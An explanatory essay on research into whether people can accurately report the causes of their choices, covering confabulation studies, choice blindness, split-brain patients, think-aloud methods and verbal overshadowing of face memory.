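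In another study, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and then did a word association task. Eight of the pairs were meant to bring particular answers to mind. For example, a student who had learned "ocean–moon" might be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, these pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The researchers then asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

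When the researchers asked directly whether the pairs could have had an effect, about a third of the students said they probably had. Nisbett and Wilson compared the number of students who claimed an influence with an estimate of how many the pairs had really influenced. The claims ranged from 0% to 244% of the estimate, depending on the answer, so the students who said yes may have been guessing.

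Some of these explanations may have been right. If a word pair raises the share of people who say "Tide" from 10% to 20%, about half of those who say it would have said it anyway, and for them the main cause may have been the advertising or their mother's use of Tide. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people in their studies may often have been right that something else mattered more than the cause under test, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

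People also named causes that had no effect. In one experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Removing a description of the baby's messy crib from some versions made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other. Students who saw the cold version rated his accent, looks and mannerisms as more irritating, and they said that these had made them dislike him. His accent and looks were the same in both versions, which indicates that disliking him made the students find these traits irritating.

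Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about the causes of their behaviour. But most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many of the things they expected to have no effect did influence them. Nisbett and Wilson were thus about as bad at guessing the causes of people's behaviour as the people themselves.

### The two-string problem

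The psychologist Norman Maier published a similar finding about problem solving in 1931. He hung two cords from the ceiling of a room full of objects such as poles, clamps and extension cords, and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People easily found some solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and each time Maier asked for a different one. Most people could not find the solution he was waiting for, tying a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum.

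After people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set one of the cords swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord, swung it and caught it while holding the other. When Maier asked how they had come up with the idea, people said that it had just dawned on them or that it was the only thing left. A psychology professor gave a more detailed account, saying he had thought of swinging across a river and pictured monkeys swinging from trees.

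With persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of Maier's participants said that the moving cord had helped them. Another of Maier's results makes it doubtful that they had observed this in their own minds. Before giving some participants the useful hint, he showed them a weight twirling on a cord, which he had already found did not help people solve the problem. All of them said that the twirling weight had helped and that the useful hint had played no part. Seeing a weight on a cord sounds like a good reason for thinking of tying a weight to a cord, so people who were only guessing would choose it.

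### Why Nisbett and Wilson asked people who weren't there

A person who gives the right reason could have observed it in her own mind or inferred it from a good theory. Her answer is the same in both cases, so Nisbett and Wilson compared participants with observers, who had only heard or read a description of the situation. Observers can't look into a participant's mind, so they have to rely on theories about what people usually do. If participants also have privileged access, meaning knowledge of their own states that an outsider with the same behavioural evidence lacks, their accounts should be more accurate than the observers' guesses.

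In their research on emergencies, Bibb Latané and John Darley found, for example, that people who overheard someone apparently having a seizure were less likely to help if more people had heard it. The participants always denied that the others had influenced them. Latané and Darley then described the experiments to people who had not taken part, and they also said that the presence of others would not influence anyone.

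Nisbett made a more detailed comparison with Nancy Bellows. Female participants read a long application from a woman who wanted to work as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details:

- whether the application made it clear that she was physically attractive
- whether she had excellent academic credentials
- whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk
- whether she had been in a serious car accident
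- whether the participant expected to meet her

Participants rated how much they liked the applicant and how intelligent, sympathetic and flexible she seemed. They then said how the details had affected each rating. The observers saw no application and only answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was quite attractive.

The researchers calculated the actual effect of each detail by comparing the average ratings of participants who had and had not read it. The table shows the correlations between these effects, the participants' reports and the observers' guesses. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

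| Rating | Participants' reports with observers' guesses | Participants' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were very accurate about what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. Good grades are widely seen as a sign of intelligence. On the other three ratings, participants' reports had little or no relation to what had actually affected them, and the observers made much the same mistakes.

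The result for intelligence is weak evidence on its own, because any two accurate accounts will agree. If a man limps after stubbing his toe, a bystander who saw it can explain the limp as well as he can, but this doesn't show that he is guessing. The other ratings are stronger evidence, because if the participants had seen even part of the process that made them like the applicant, their accounts should have differed from the observers' guesses and been closer to the truth. Without the observers, someone could accept that people often make mistakes about themselves and still believe that they dimly see the process. The comparison lets Nisbett and Wilson explain the mistakes and the correct answers in the same way.

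They concluded that psychologists should not count a correct explanation as evidence of self-awareness unless it is more accurate than an observer's. For example, a stockbroker may correctly describe how much weight she gives a company's earnings, but she learned that rule in her training and could have recited it before seeing the company's figures.

### What the critics objected to

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in the same journal in 1978. According to the summary on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, they objected that Nisbett and Wilson had used inappropriate statistical tests, defined causality incorrectly and stated their theory in a way that made it impossible to refute. They also reanalysed Nisbett and Bellows's experiment and found clear evidence that participants had some access to their mental processes. They recommended that psychologists study the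 conditions under which people have this access instead of asking whether they have it at all.

The objection that nothing could refute the theory has some force. Nisbett and Wilson treat a wrong explanation as evidence that people can't observe their mental processes, and a right one as a theory that happened to fit. They accept that it would count against them if participants explained their behaviour more accurately than observers can. But they expect this to happen occasionally, because people know private facts about themselves, such as that they have always hated strangers slapping them on the back. If participants did better than observers, Nisbett and Wilson could attribute it to this private knowledge.

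The correlations in the table are also limited because each one compares group averages for only five details. If everyone overestimated the effect of the car accident by the same amount, but the people it affected most also reported the largest effects, the averages would reflect the shared error but not what each person knew about herself. Nobody could check for such knowledge from the ratings alone, because each participant read only one version of the application.

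Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called Nisbett and Wilson's review selective and argued that the pair's own data could be the result of demand characteristics, which are cues in an experiment from which participants can guess the answer the researcher expects. In one of the pair's studies, a power saw made a noise in the hall during a film. Afterwards the experimenter apologised and asked the viewers whether the noise had influenced their ratings, which suggested that the answer was yes. The noise had made no detectable difference, but 55% said that it had lowered at least one rating.

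Adair and Spinner also thought that the comparison with observers confounded the test. If participants and observers both picked up on what a question seemed to suggest, they could give the same answers even if the participants knew the real reasons for their behaviour. Such demand characteristics are a much less convincing explanation of the stocking study, because the interviewer's question about position invited people to say yes and nearly everyone said no.

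### Knowing a thought without knowing its cause

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan to do, usually much better than anyone watching them. They called this knowledge of *content* and distinguished it from knowledge of the *process* that connects a cause to a judgment. They argued that people confuse the two partly because they can often describe intermediate results. The professor in Maier's experiment probably did picture monkeys, and the picture may have helped him. But it was not the process by which he solved the problem, and he could not tell from it why monkeys had come to mind just after Maier touched the cord.

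They also describe an acquaintance who was sure he knew how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. This may well have been true, but he still couldn't say how he had remembered his uncle's surname.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article about the stocking study, uses a similar distinction to criticise the sceptics. It argues that they have looked for the wrong thing, because introspection is about the decision process, not its psychological causes. On this view, a shopper could correctly say that she had felt each pair, hesitated between two and settled on the last one, even though she had no idea that the order of the stockings had affected her.

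Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study doesn't justify concluding that people know nothing about how they make decisions. They concede that people might have done better if the experimenters had interrupted them during the process or trained them to pay attention to it, and psychologists have since found conditions in which people report the steps of their thinking accurately. But the interviewer asked the shoppers why they had chosen a pair, which is a question about causes rather than steps, and the shoppers answered without any sign of doubt.

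### What counts as confabulation

Psychologists call explanations like these confabulations. The word comes from the study of patients with memory disorders, who sometimes describe events that never happened and believe what they say. In research on self-knowledge, a confabulation is a false explanation that someone gives without knowing it is false or intending to deceive. A shopper who knows she picked the nearest pair but praises the weave to seem discerning is lying. A shopper who says "I'm only guessing, but perhaps it was the weave" isn't confabulating either, because she has warned her listener that she may be wrong.

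A confabulated explanation makes a false claim about the cause, so a student who explains his answer "Tide" by saying that his mother uses it may be confabulating even if she does. People can also reach a true explanation by the same guesswork that produces false ones. Nisbett and Wilson would say that the participants did this when they explained their ratings of intelligence. Because their explanations were true, they weren't confabulating, but on this view they had no more insight into their own minds than when they explained their liking for the applicant.

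To show that someone has confabulated, a researcher needs evidence about both the real cause and what the person believed. Nisbett and Wilson's studies provide better evidence about causes than about beliefs, and they show causes only for the group, not for individuals. The stocking study shows that position influenced some of the 52 people, but not which ones, because anyone who chose the pair on the right might have chosen it wherever it was.

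### Defending a choice nobody made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues describe a way to catch people giving reasons that could not be right. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had picked it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had not chosen. A second card was hidden behind each photograph, and the experimenter's sleeve covered the switch.

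The researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked because the experimenter had performed it badly. The other 118 noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more than people who had two or five seconds, but even those with unlimited time who saw pairs of quite different faces noticed no more than 27%. Including swaps that people identified in interviews afterwards, the overall figure was at most 26%. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed such a swap if someone had tried it.

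People explained choices they had not made much as they explained their real ones. Raters who did not know which were which found no difference in how emotional, detailed or confident the explanations were. Some explanations clearly described the face in the photograph people had been handed, not the one they had chosen. A man who had chosen a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair. Others fitted only the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said she had picked her for her smile. Most were too vague to classify, since a remark such as "she has a nice face" could be about anyone.

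Johansson and colleagues mention a radical interpretation, on which people normally make up their reasons and truthful reports are what need a special explanation. Their results are compatible with this but are not strong evidence for it, because two explanations can be equally long and confident even if one comes from memory and the other was made up on the spot. The method also cannot show whether people who were given the photograph they had chosen reported their real reason for choosing it. Still, in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) present the method, which they call choice blindness, as the research programme that Nisbett and Wilson's much-cited article had never inspired.

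### How often people notice the swap

If a participant notices the swap but pretends not to, she is inventing reasons, not confabulating, because she knows she didn't make that choice. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, Johansson believed the interviews showed a real effect rather than participants' fear of saying that something odd was going on.

Later researchers have found very different rates of detection:

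- In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people noticed 34% of the swaps between neutral faces and 18% of the swaps between sad ones, counting those they identified afterwards.
- In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, the researchers changed three ratings that each of 88 people had given, and people noticed 40.5% of the changes.
- In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, people noticed 18.9% of swaps at the time but 60.9% at some point.
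- In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about 10% of the adolescents noticed a swap at the time and more than half in retrospect. Among younger children choosing toys, about half noticed at the time.

Some people report the switch only when asked later. They may have noticed it at the time and kept quiet, or worked it out afterwards, once questions had made them suspicious. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments designed to find out which. In the first, 41 people looked at pairs of colour photographs on a computer and picked the one they thought had scored higher in a photography competition. On 8 of 30 trials, the computer then showed them the photograph they had not picked and asked them to explain their choice.

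Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. At the end, the researchers told them about the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30. They identified 84% of the swaps and rarely picked an ordinary pair. The ten people who had never mentioned a swap identified just as many as the rest. Nine of them said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others, who had mentioned some swaps but not all, often thought they had pressed the wrong key.

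The researchers also measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary trials, even when people had not mentioned the swap. This fits the idea that people noticed those swaps, but pupil size can't show whether a person was aware of what surprised her. An earlier team had seen the same widening and attributed it to extra mental effort in people who hadn't noticed.

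The second experiment is closer to the original because its 23 participants chose between black-and-white photographs of women's faces. They mentioned 60% of the swaps at the time, but later identified only 20 of the 68 they had not mentioned. Grassi and colleagues suggest that such faces are easy to forget, so people may fail to identify a swap they did notice. If so, we can't tell from a low score on the memory test whether people forgot the swaps or never noticed them.

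These figures don't apply directly to the 2005 study, because Grassi and colleagues swapped eight pictures per person instead of three and gave people five seconds to look at the swapped picture before they spoke. People also suspect a computer more easily than a photograph they have just watched someone hand them. On the other hand, they may find it more awkward to accuse a person sitting opposite them of cheating. The 2005 figure of 13% counts only people who gave some sign of noticing, so it is best read as a minimum.

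Choice blindness is therefore weaker evidence of confabulation than it first seemed. Some people noticed the swap but said nothing. Others may have changed their minds when they saw the second picture, in which case "I like her smile" would be a true account of a new preference. But in Grassi's experiment with faces, participants neither mentioned about a quarter of the swaps at the time nor identified them later, so some of them were probably sincere in explaining a choice they had never made.

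### The chicken and the snow shovel

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres, to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. In these patients, an experimenter could know the real cause of an action and also know that the part of the brain that speaks had no information about that cause.

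When a person stares at a point, the signal from a picture flashed briefly to one side of it goes first to the opposite hemisphere of the brain. Normally the information then passes between the hemispheres, but after the operation most of it can't. Each hemisphere also mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people only the left hemisphere can speak.

In the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. two pictures at once, one to each hemisphere. He then looked freely at a set of other pictures and pointed with each hand to one that went with what he had seen.

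| | Left hemisphere | Right hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| Picture it saw | A chicken's claw | A snowy scene |
| Hand it mainly controls | Right | Left |
| What that hand pointed to | A chicken | A snow shovel |
| Can it speak? | Yes | No |

P.S.'s right hand matched the claw with a chicken, and his left hand matched the snow with a shovel. When the experimenters asked why he had chosen those pictures, his left hemisphere had to answer. It had seen the claw but not the snow, and it could see his left hand pointing to a shovel. P.S. replied that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

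The first half of his answer was correct, but the second was a confabulation, since the snow had prompted him to point to the shovel. Instead of saying that he didn't know why his left hand had chosen it, he immediately gave a sensible reason. Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an *interpreter*, a system that constantly looks for explanations of events, including the person's own actions, using whatever information it has. This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's idea that people explain themselves by finding a plausible cause. The case is clearer than the stocking study because the experimenters knew what had made this particular man point to that picture.

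It is less clear how far this applies to other people. Very few people have had the operation, and researchers have tested only some of them in detail. All had severe epilepsy, which may have changed how their brains were organised long before the surgery. Generalising from P.S. to people with intact brains therefore requires separate evidence.

The operation itself can't provide that support. P.S. was wrong about the shovel because information about the snow could not reach the hemisphere that spoke, and in an intact brain it normally could. The people in the stocking study had seen where each pair lay, and any of them could have said "because it was on the right". They gave other reasons because position didn't seem to them like a reason for preferring a pair of stockings. P.S. shows that a person can give a fluent and sincere explanation when the real cause is unavailable to him. Experiments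 are needed to find out how often people with intact brains are in a similar position, and the best of those experiments have mostly studied small choices that people had little reason to care about.

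## When people report their thinking accurately

Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can accurately say what they are attending to at the moment. They make mistakes when asked later or asked why, because they may then have to work out an answer instead of remembering one. This theory would explain why most people doing a sum in their heads can say which digit they are carrying, while nobody in the stocking study mentioned position as a reason for choosing a pair.

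### What passes through attention

Like most psychologists of their time, Ericsson and Simon assumed that a person attends to only a few things at once, perhaps four, and holds them briefly in short-term memory. She can report these directly. Some also enter long-term memory, so she may be able to recall them later, though with gaps and mix-ups. She has no memory of anything she never attended to.

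When someone multiplies 17 by 45, she attends to the carried 3, the 315 and the 765, and could report any of them. When she adds 3 to 4, the 7 comes to mind with no steps to report. Recognising a familiar face is much the same. Practice can also make steps automatic, so a beginner may be able to describe steps that an expert no longer notices.

People tend to go quiet when a task gets hard, and a thought that leads straight to the next one may be gone before they can say it. A record of what someone said while thinking therefore shows what she thought more reliably than it rules out other thoughts.

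What people say they are doing usually matches what they do. In one kind of experiment, people stated the rule they were following each time they sorted a card into a pile. A 1962 report claimed that the stated rules often didn't match where the cards went. Two other psychologists, Dulany and O'Connell, repeated the experiment and found that some of the rules were ambiguous when applied to the pictures on the cards. In 34,408 trials, people sorted a card against their stated rule only 11 times.

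### Three kinds of request

Ericsson and Simon distinguished requests by how much extra work the speaker has to do before she can answer.

| Request | Extra work | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Speak thoughts that are already in words (Level 1) | None | Same steps at the same speed |
| Put other thoughts, such as images, into words (Level 2) | Finding the words | Same steps, perhaps more slowly, and the record may have gaps |
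| Explain, justify or pick out particular information (Level 3) | Producing information she might not otherwise have attended to | The steps may change, and so may performance |

A think-aloud protocol is a record of what someone says while solving a problem, without being asked to explain. The instructions matter because many people start explaining themselves as soon as someone is listening. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) recommends a few warm-up exercises, such as multiplying 24 by 36. Someone doing this properly says things like "carry the 2", "fourteen" and "one forty four", and rarely finishes a sentence or corrects a slip of the tongue.

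Ericsson and Simon compare these fragments to Vygotsky's description of inner speech as disconnected and incomplete. The "fourteen" she says aloud is the number she is about to use, so the words are part of the process, like the muttering of the woman working out 47 × 6. To explain the sum to a friend, she would have to order the steps, fill in what she left out and check that her friend was following. She might even switch to a tidier method that was easier to explain.

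Early experiments mostly agreed with these predictions. In one, 40 people thought aloud while working out which feature, such as size or colour, distinguished the correct letter in each pair, and 20 people did so silently. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, but the people who spoke took around 50% longer. Ericsson and Simon would expect this if people were looking at the letters and then finding words for them. In another experiment, people doing mental multiplication, which is already largely verbal, were no slower when speaking.

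Giving reasons had a much larger effect. In a 1962 experiment, people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks from one peg to another. Those who had to give a reason for each move needed fewer moves and later did much better on a harder version with six disks. In a follow-up, people who gave their reasons only in their heads improved as much as those who said them aloud, so the benefit came from thinking of reasons, not from talking.

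Looking for reasons made the people who gave them plan as they solved the puzzle. Their explanations may have accurately described what they were doing, but would have been a poor guide to how they would have solved it in silence.

### Does thinking aloud change the thinking?

By 1980, only a few studies had directly compared people thinking aloud during a task with people working in silence. By 2011, Fox, Ericsson and Best could combine 94 such studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* They expressed the effect as a correlation, *r*, between speaking and performance.

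The correlation between thinking aloud and task scores was *r* = −0.03, which was not distinguishable from zero. It would account for less than 0.1% of the variation in scores. The result held after accounting for whether the task was mainly visual. People who had to describe or explain their thinking did reliably better than people who worked in silence. All kinds of speaking tended to slow people down.

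Ericsson was testing his own theory here, although most of the data came from other researchers. An average near zero can also hide effects that differ from task to task. In *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes*, Fox and Charness (2010) found that older adults scored higher on Raven's Matrices, a test of reasoning about patterns, when they thought aloud. According to the review *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, whether thinking aloud changes performance may depend on the task. Describing something can also make people worse at a task, such as recognising faces.

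Equal scores don't prove that people took the same steps, so it is better to compare the steps themselves when there is a record of them. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell did this with logic proofs, comparing seven people who thought aloud with 64 who worked silently on the same two problems. Both groups tried much the same steps, including the same dead ends, about equally often.

Think-aloud studies are usually small because a researcher has to turn each recording into a list of steps by hand. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated this work. They had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers using basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 1, 2, 3 and 4, for example, a player can multiply them all. Software transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a diagram of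 the calculations the person had tried.

After excluding unusable recordings, Wurgaft and colleagues had 4,947 attempts to analyse. They estimate that coding these by hand would have taken 816 hours, while the model took less than two hours and cost $74. Its diagrams matched those of two human coders less well than the coders' diagrams matched each other, but the researchers considered the gap small enough for the model's diagrams to be useful.

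People who thought aloud solved 49% of the problems, compared with 53% in a silent group of 60. The difference was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.067). The think-aloud group also took about seven seconds longer per problem. Problems that were hard for one group were hard for the other, so there was no sign that speaking changed how people approached them.

The transcripts also suggest why people failed. Participants solved only 20% of the problems that required division, compared with 59% of the others. In the transcripts, 47% of those who failed a division problem never tried dividing, though some may have considered it without saying so. In 1,240 of the original 6,400 attempts, people said nothing relevant to the task, even though the software reminded them to speak whenever they had been quiet for too long.

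### Reporting how one chooses

A person doing a sum can say the intermediate results aloud. Someone choosing a home, like someone choosing stockings, has to weigh several qualities against each other and may not do it in words. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested how well people know which qualities they gave weight to in such choices.

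In the first of their studies, each participant made 100 choices between two imaginary homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants had to wait seven seconds before choosing. They were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would be asked about it. In the second study, each person saw a different set of homes. In the third, people chose between real films and then had to watch the trailer for a film they had picked, which gave them some reason to choose carefully.

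The researchers used the choices to estimate how much each attribute mattered to each person. In the standard model, the value of home *A* is

$$V(A) = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + \dots + w_9a_9$$

$a_1$ might be the home's size, scaled from 0 for the smallest home to 1 for the largest, and $w_1$ is the weight this person gives to size. If the homes range from 1,000 to 3,000 square feet, a home of 2,000 square feet scores 0.5. Someone who keeps choosing the larger home despite its poor kitchen probably gives size a high weight and kitchens a low one. A computer finds the weights that best fit all 100 choices.

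Many people use a simpler method to choose between homes. They may look at a single attribute, treat every attribute they care about as equally important, or notice only that one home is larger and not by how much. People can combine these shortcuts, and Morris and colleagues tested which of six methods best fitted each person. Only 40% used the full calculation, which takes into account how important each attribute is and how much the homes differ on it. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, so they may have marked some accurate reports as wrong.

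After making their choices, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said whether they had used each shortcut. The researchers then correlated each person's nine reported weights with the nine weights estimated from that person's choices.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
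| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, for each person's three most important attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| People who reported the right method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

A person who judges homes only by size can get a perfect correlation just by saying so. About half the people in the studies of homes used a single attribute, compared with 15% in the study of films. When the researchers left these people out, the correlations fell only a little, as the second row of the table shows. People might also know which attributes they ignored but have little idea how much they cared about the rest. The third row shows that this explains at most a small part of the correlations for homes, and a somewhat larger part for films.

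People were much less accurate about their method. Between a third and a half named the right one, while guessing would have been right a sixth of the time. Someone may know she cared about size without having noticed whether she considered how much bigger one home was. Accuracy varied greatly between people, from near perfect to worse than chance. People who described themselves in questionnaires as insightful were not reliably more accurate.

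Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average, the scientists expected a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, the result of the first study, and none predicted higher. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. The scientists' forecasts about method averaged 36%, which was almost exactly right. They thus underestimated how well people know what they care about, but not how well people know how they combine those concerns into a choice.

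### What an observer could have worked out

A participant who had picked the larger home 90 times out of 100 could have guessed that size mattered to her without remembering anything about her thinking. To find out how much of the accuracy came from such inferences, Morris and colleagues recruited observers. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and reported that person's weights and method. The researchers paid the observers, but not the original participants, more for accurate answers.

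Privileged access can then be measured as a person's accuracy about herself minus the accuracy of an observer who has seen the same choices:

$$\text{privileged access} = r_{\text{self}} - r_{\text{observer}}$$

Suppose that Maya chooses between homes that differ in only four ways, and an observer studies her choices.

| | Weight fitted to Maya's choices | Maya's report | Observer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
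| Size | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Location | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Kitchen | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Garden | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The correlation between the fitted weights and Maya's report is 0.93. The correlation with the observer's estimate is 0.40, mainly because he thinks she cares more about kitchens than about location. Maya's privileged access is 0.93 − 0.40 = 0.53. Suppose her brother always picks the larger home. He says he cares only about size, and anyone who looks at his choices says the same about him. Both correlations are 1, so his privileged access is 0, although his report is perfect.

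In the real studies, participants' average correlations were 0.17 higher than observers' for homes and 0.25 higher for films. Observers averaged about 0.63 and 0.32, respectively. Participants were less accurate about their film choices than their home choices, but they had a bigger advantage over observers with films, which observers found much harder to work out. Participants were also somewhat more likely than observers to report the right method. By the same measure, participants in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment had no advantage over observers. Researchers have since given language models similar tests.

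A positive difference shows that people know something observers don't, but not how they know it. Maya may have noticed herself thinking about location as she chose. Or she may remember turning down a flat last year because it was too far from work, and infer that she must have cared about location this time too. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of such inference. If participants were relying on it, those with more experience of choosing homes or films should have had more memories to draw on and been more accurate, and observers of a similar age and background should have been better at guessing their preferences. The researchers found neither effect. They consider direct introspection more plausible but accept that they haven't ruled out inference.

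### Why people were right about homes and wrong about stockings

Ericsson and Simon did not dispute Nisbett and Wilson's results, but they thought the experimenters had asked questions that nobody could have answered from memory. Each shopper saw the stockings in one arrangement, so she could not remember how she would have chosen from another. The students who read about the drowned baby had to say how they would have felt about a version they had never read. Answering either question correctly requires comparing groups of people, which only the experimenters could do.

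They also had an explanation for Maier's two-string problem. Everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the moving cord. Its movement may have led the others to the solution so quickly that they kept no memory of it.

This reply has a weakness, which Ericsson and Simon partly acknowledge. Nobody had recorded what people attended to in those experiments, so whenever a report was wrong, a defender of the theory could say that the person had never attended to the real cause. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson could say of any correct report that the person's theory about the cause happened to be right. Ericsson and Simon made a riskier prediction when they said that thinking aloud would leave performance unchanged and explaining would not. The analysis by Fox and colleagues tested both parts of that prediction and contradicted neither.

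In the study of homes, Morris and colleagues asked general questions after 100 choices, and people answered them well. Ericsson and Simon distrusted such questions after a long series of trials because people may answer by guessing. But their theory allows that someone who follows the same procedure every time may know it well enough to describe it without remembering any particular trial. By the end, a participant who cared about kitchens had probably looked for a good one dozens of times. In the choice-blindness experiments, people explained their choice of a face within seconds, and many still gave reasons for a choice they had never made. A recent memory doesn't help much if the person never noticed why she preferred the face.

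The people choosing homes also had questions that were easier to answer accurately. The table listed everything the researchers would later ask about, and the instructions told participants to watch how they were choosing. They had to say how much they cared about features such as size, which most people would accept as a reason for choosing a home. The researchers didn't ask whether they tended to pick whichever home came first. Because the order of the homes was shuffled, someone with a slight bias toward the first one could still have reported all nine weights correctly, and might have denied the bias as firmly as the shoppers denied the effect of position.

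Most real choices don't come with a table of attributes, and Morris and colleagues think people may be less aware of an attribute's influence when nobody has listed it for them. They also expect people to explain choices about other people less accurately, because they may not want to know, or to admit, that a prejudice affected them. The researchers propose an experiment closer to the stocking study. Subtle visual cues can change how people weigh attributes, so an experimenter could add such cues and ask participants whether and how their choices had changed. If participants described the change correctly, it would be hard to argue that they were only guessing from a theory about themselves.

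## When putting a thought into words makes it worse

People who had to give reasons for their moves in the Tower of Hanoi got better at the puzzle, but putting thoughts into words makes people worse at some other tasks. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing when the task is mainly non-verbal, such as recognising a face. Researchers have since used tasks that people do worse at when they verbalise to predict where writing out its reasoning would lower a language model's scores.

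### The bank robber's face

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, showed people a 44-second video of a staged bank robbery. After 20 minutes on an unrelated task, half of them spent five minutes describing the robber's face in writing, while the others listed US states and their capitals. Everyone then looked at photographs of the robber and seven other men who fitted his description, and could either pick one or say that the robber wasn't there. Those who had described him were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out.

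The result was surprising because going over something usually helps people remember it. It also mattered to the police, who ask witnesses to describe a suspect and may later show them a line-up. But other researchers found smaller effects, and Schooler remarked on the decline. A 2001 analysis of the published studies found an average effect of about 12%. Even that may have been too high, because the studies had more positive results than such small samples should have produced, which suggests that many failures were never published.

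### A replication in 31 laboratories

For *Registered Replication Report* (Alogna, Attaya and colleagues, 2014), 31 laboratories in ten countries repeated the experiment to measure the size of the effect. Schooler supplied the original video and photographs and helped write the instructions. Each laboratory registered its plans before collecting data.

Because of a mistake in the instructions, people wrote their description straight after the video and then waited 20 minutes for the line-up. The organisers had meant them to wait first and write just before the line-up, as in 1990. Before anyone had analysed the results, one laboratory spotted the error and the organisers decided to run the experiment again in the right order. The first version was still useful because it resembled another of the 1990 experiments, in which people wrote the description at once and saw the line-up about ten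 minutes later.

| | Description straight after the video | Description 20 minutes later, just before the line-up |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 31 | 22 |
| Fall in correct picks in 1990 | 22 points | 25 points |
| Fall in correct picks in 2014 | 4.0 points | 16.3 points |
| 95% confidence interval in 2014 | 0.9 to 7.2 | 12.1 to 20.5 |

With the original order, all 22 laboratories found a fall, and the average was a little below the 1990 figure. With the other order, no single laboratory's result was distinguishable from zero, and the effect became clear only when Alogna and colleagues combined all 31. Anyone who had only counted successful replications would have concluded that the effect did not exist.

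Rolf Zwaan, a psychologist whose laboratory took part in the replication, had expected it to fail because he thought the experiment was weak. In *Verbal overshadowing* (Zwaan, 2014), he reports that his laboratory found no effect but accepts that the combined results proved his intuition wrong.

Changing the order altered two delays at once, so the replication doesn't show which one matters. The effect may be large only when the line-up comes right after the description. That would make it a minor worry for the police, since witnesses usually describe a suspect well before they see a line-up. Or it may be large whenever people describe a face some time after seeing it, as most witnesses do. *Verbal overshadowing of face memory does occur in children too!* reports that describing a face still impaired memory of it when children and adults wrote the description 24 hours after seeing the face.

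### Worse memory or more caution

A witness may fail to pick the robber because she can no longer recognise him, or because she has become less willing to pick anyone. In both 2014 replications, among people who made a mistake, those who had described the robber were more likely to say he wasn't there and less likely to pick the wrong man. This looks like caution, but the robber was in every line-up, so the researchers couldn't check whether people who had described him would also have made fewer false accusations if he had been absent.

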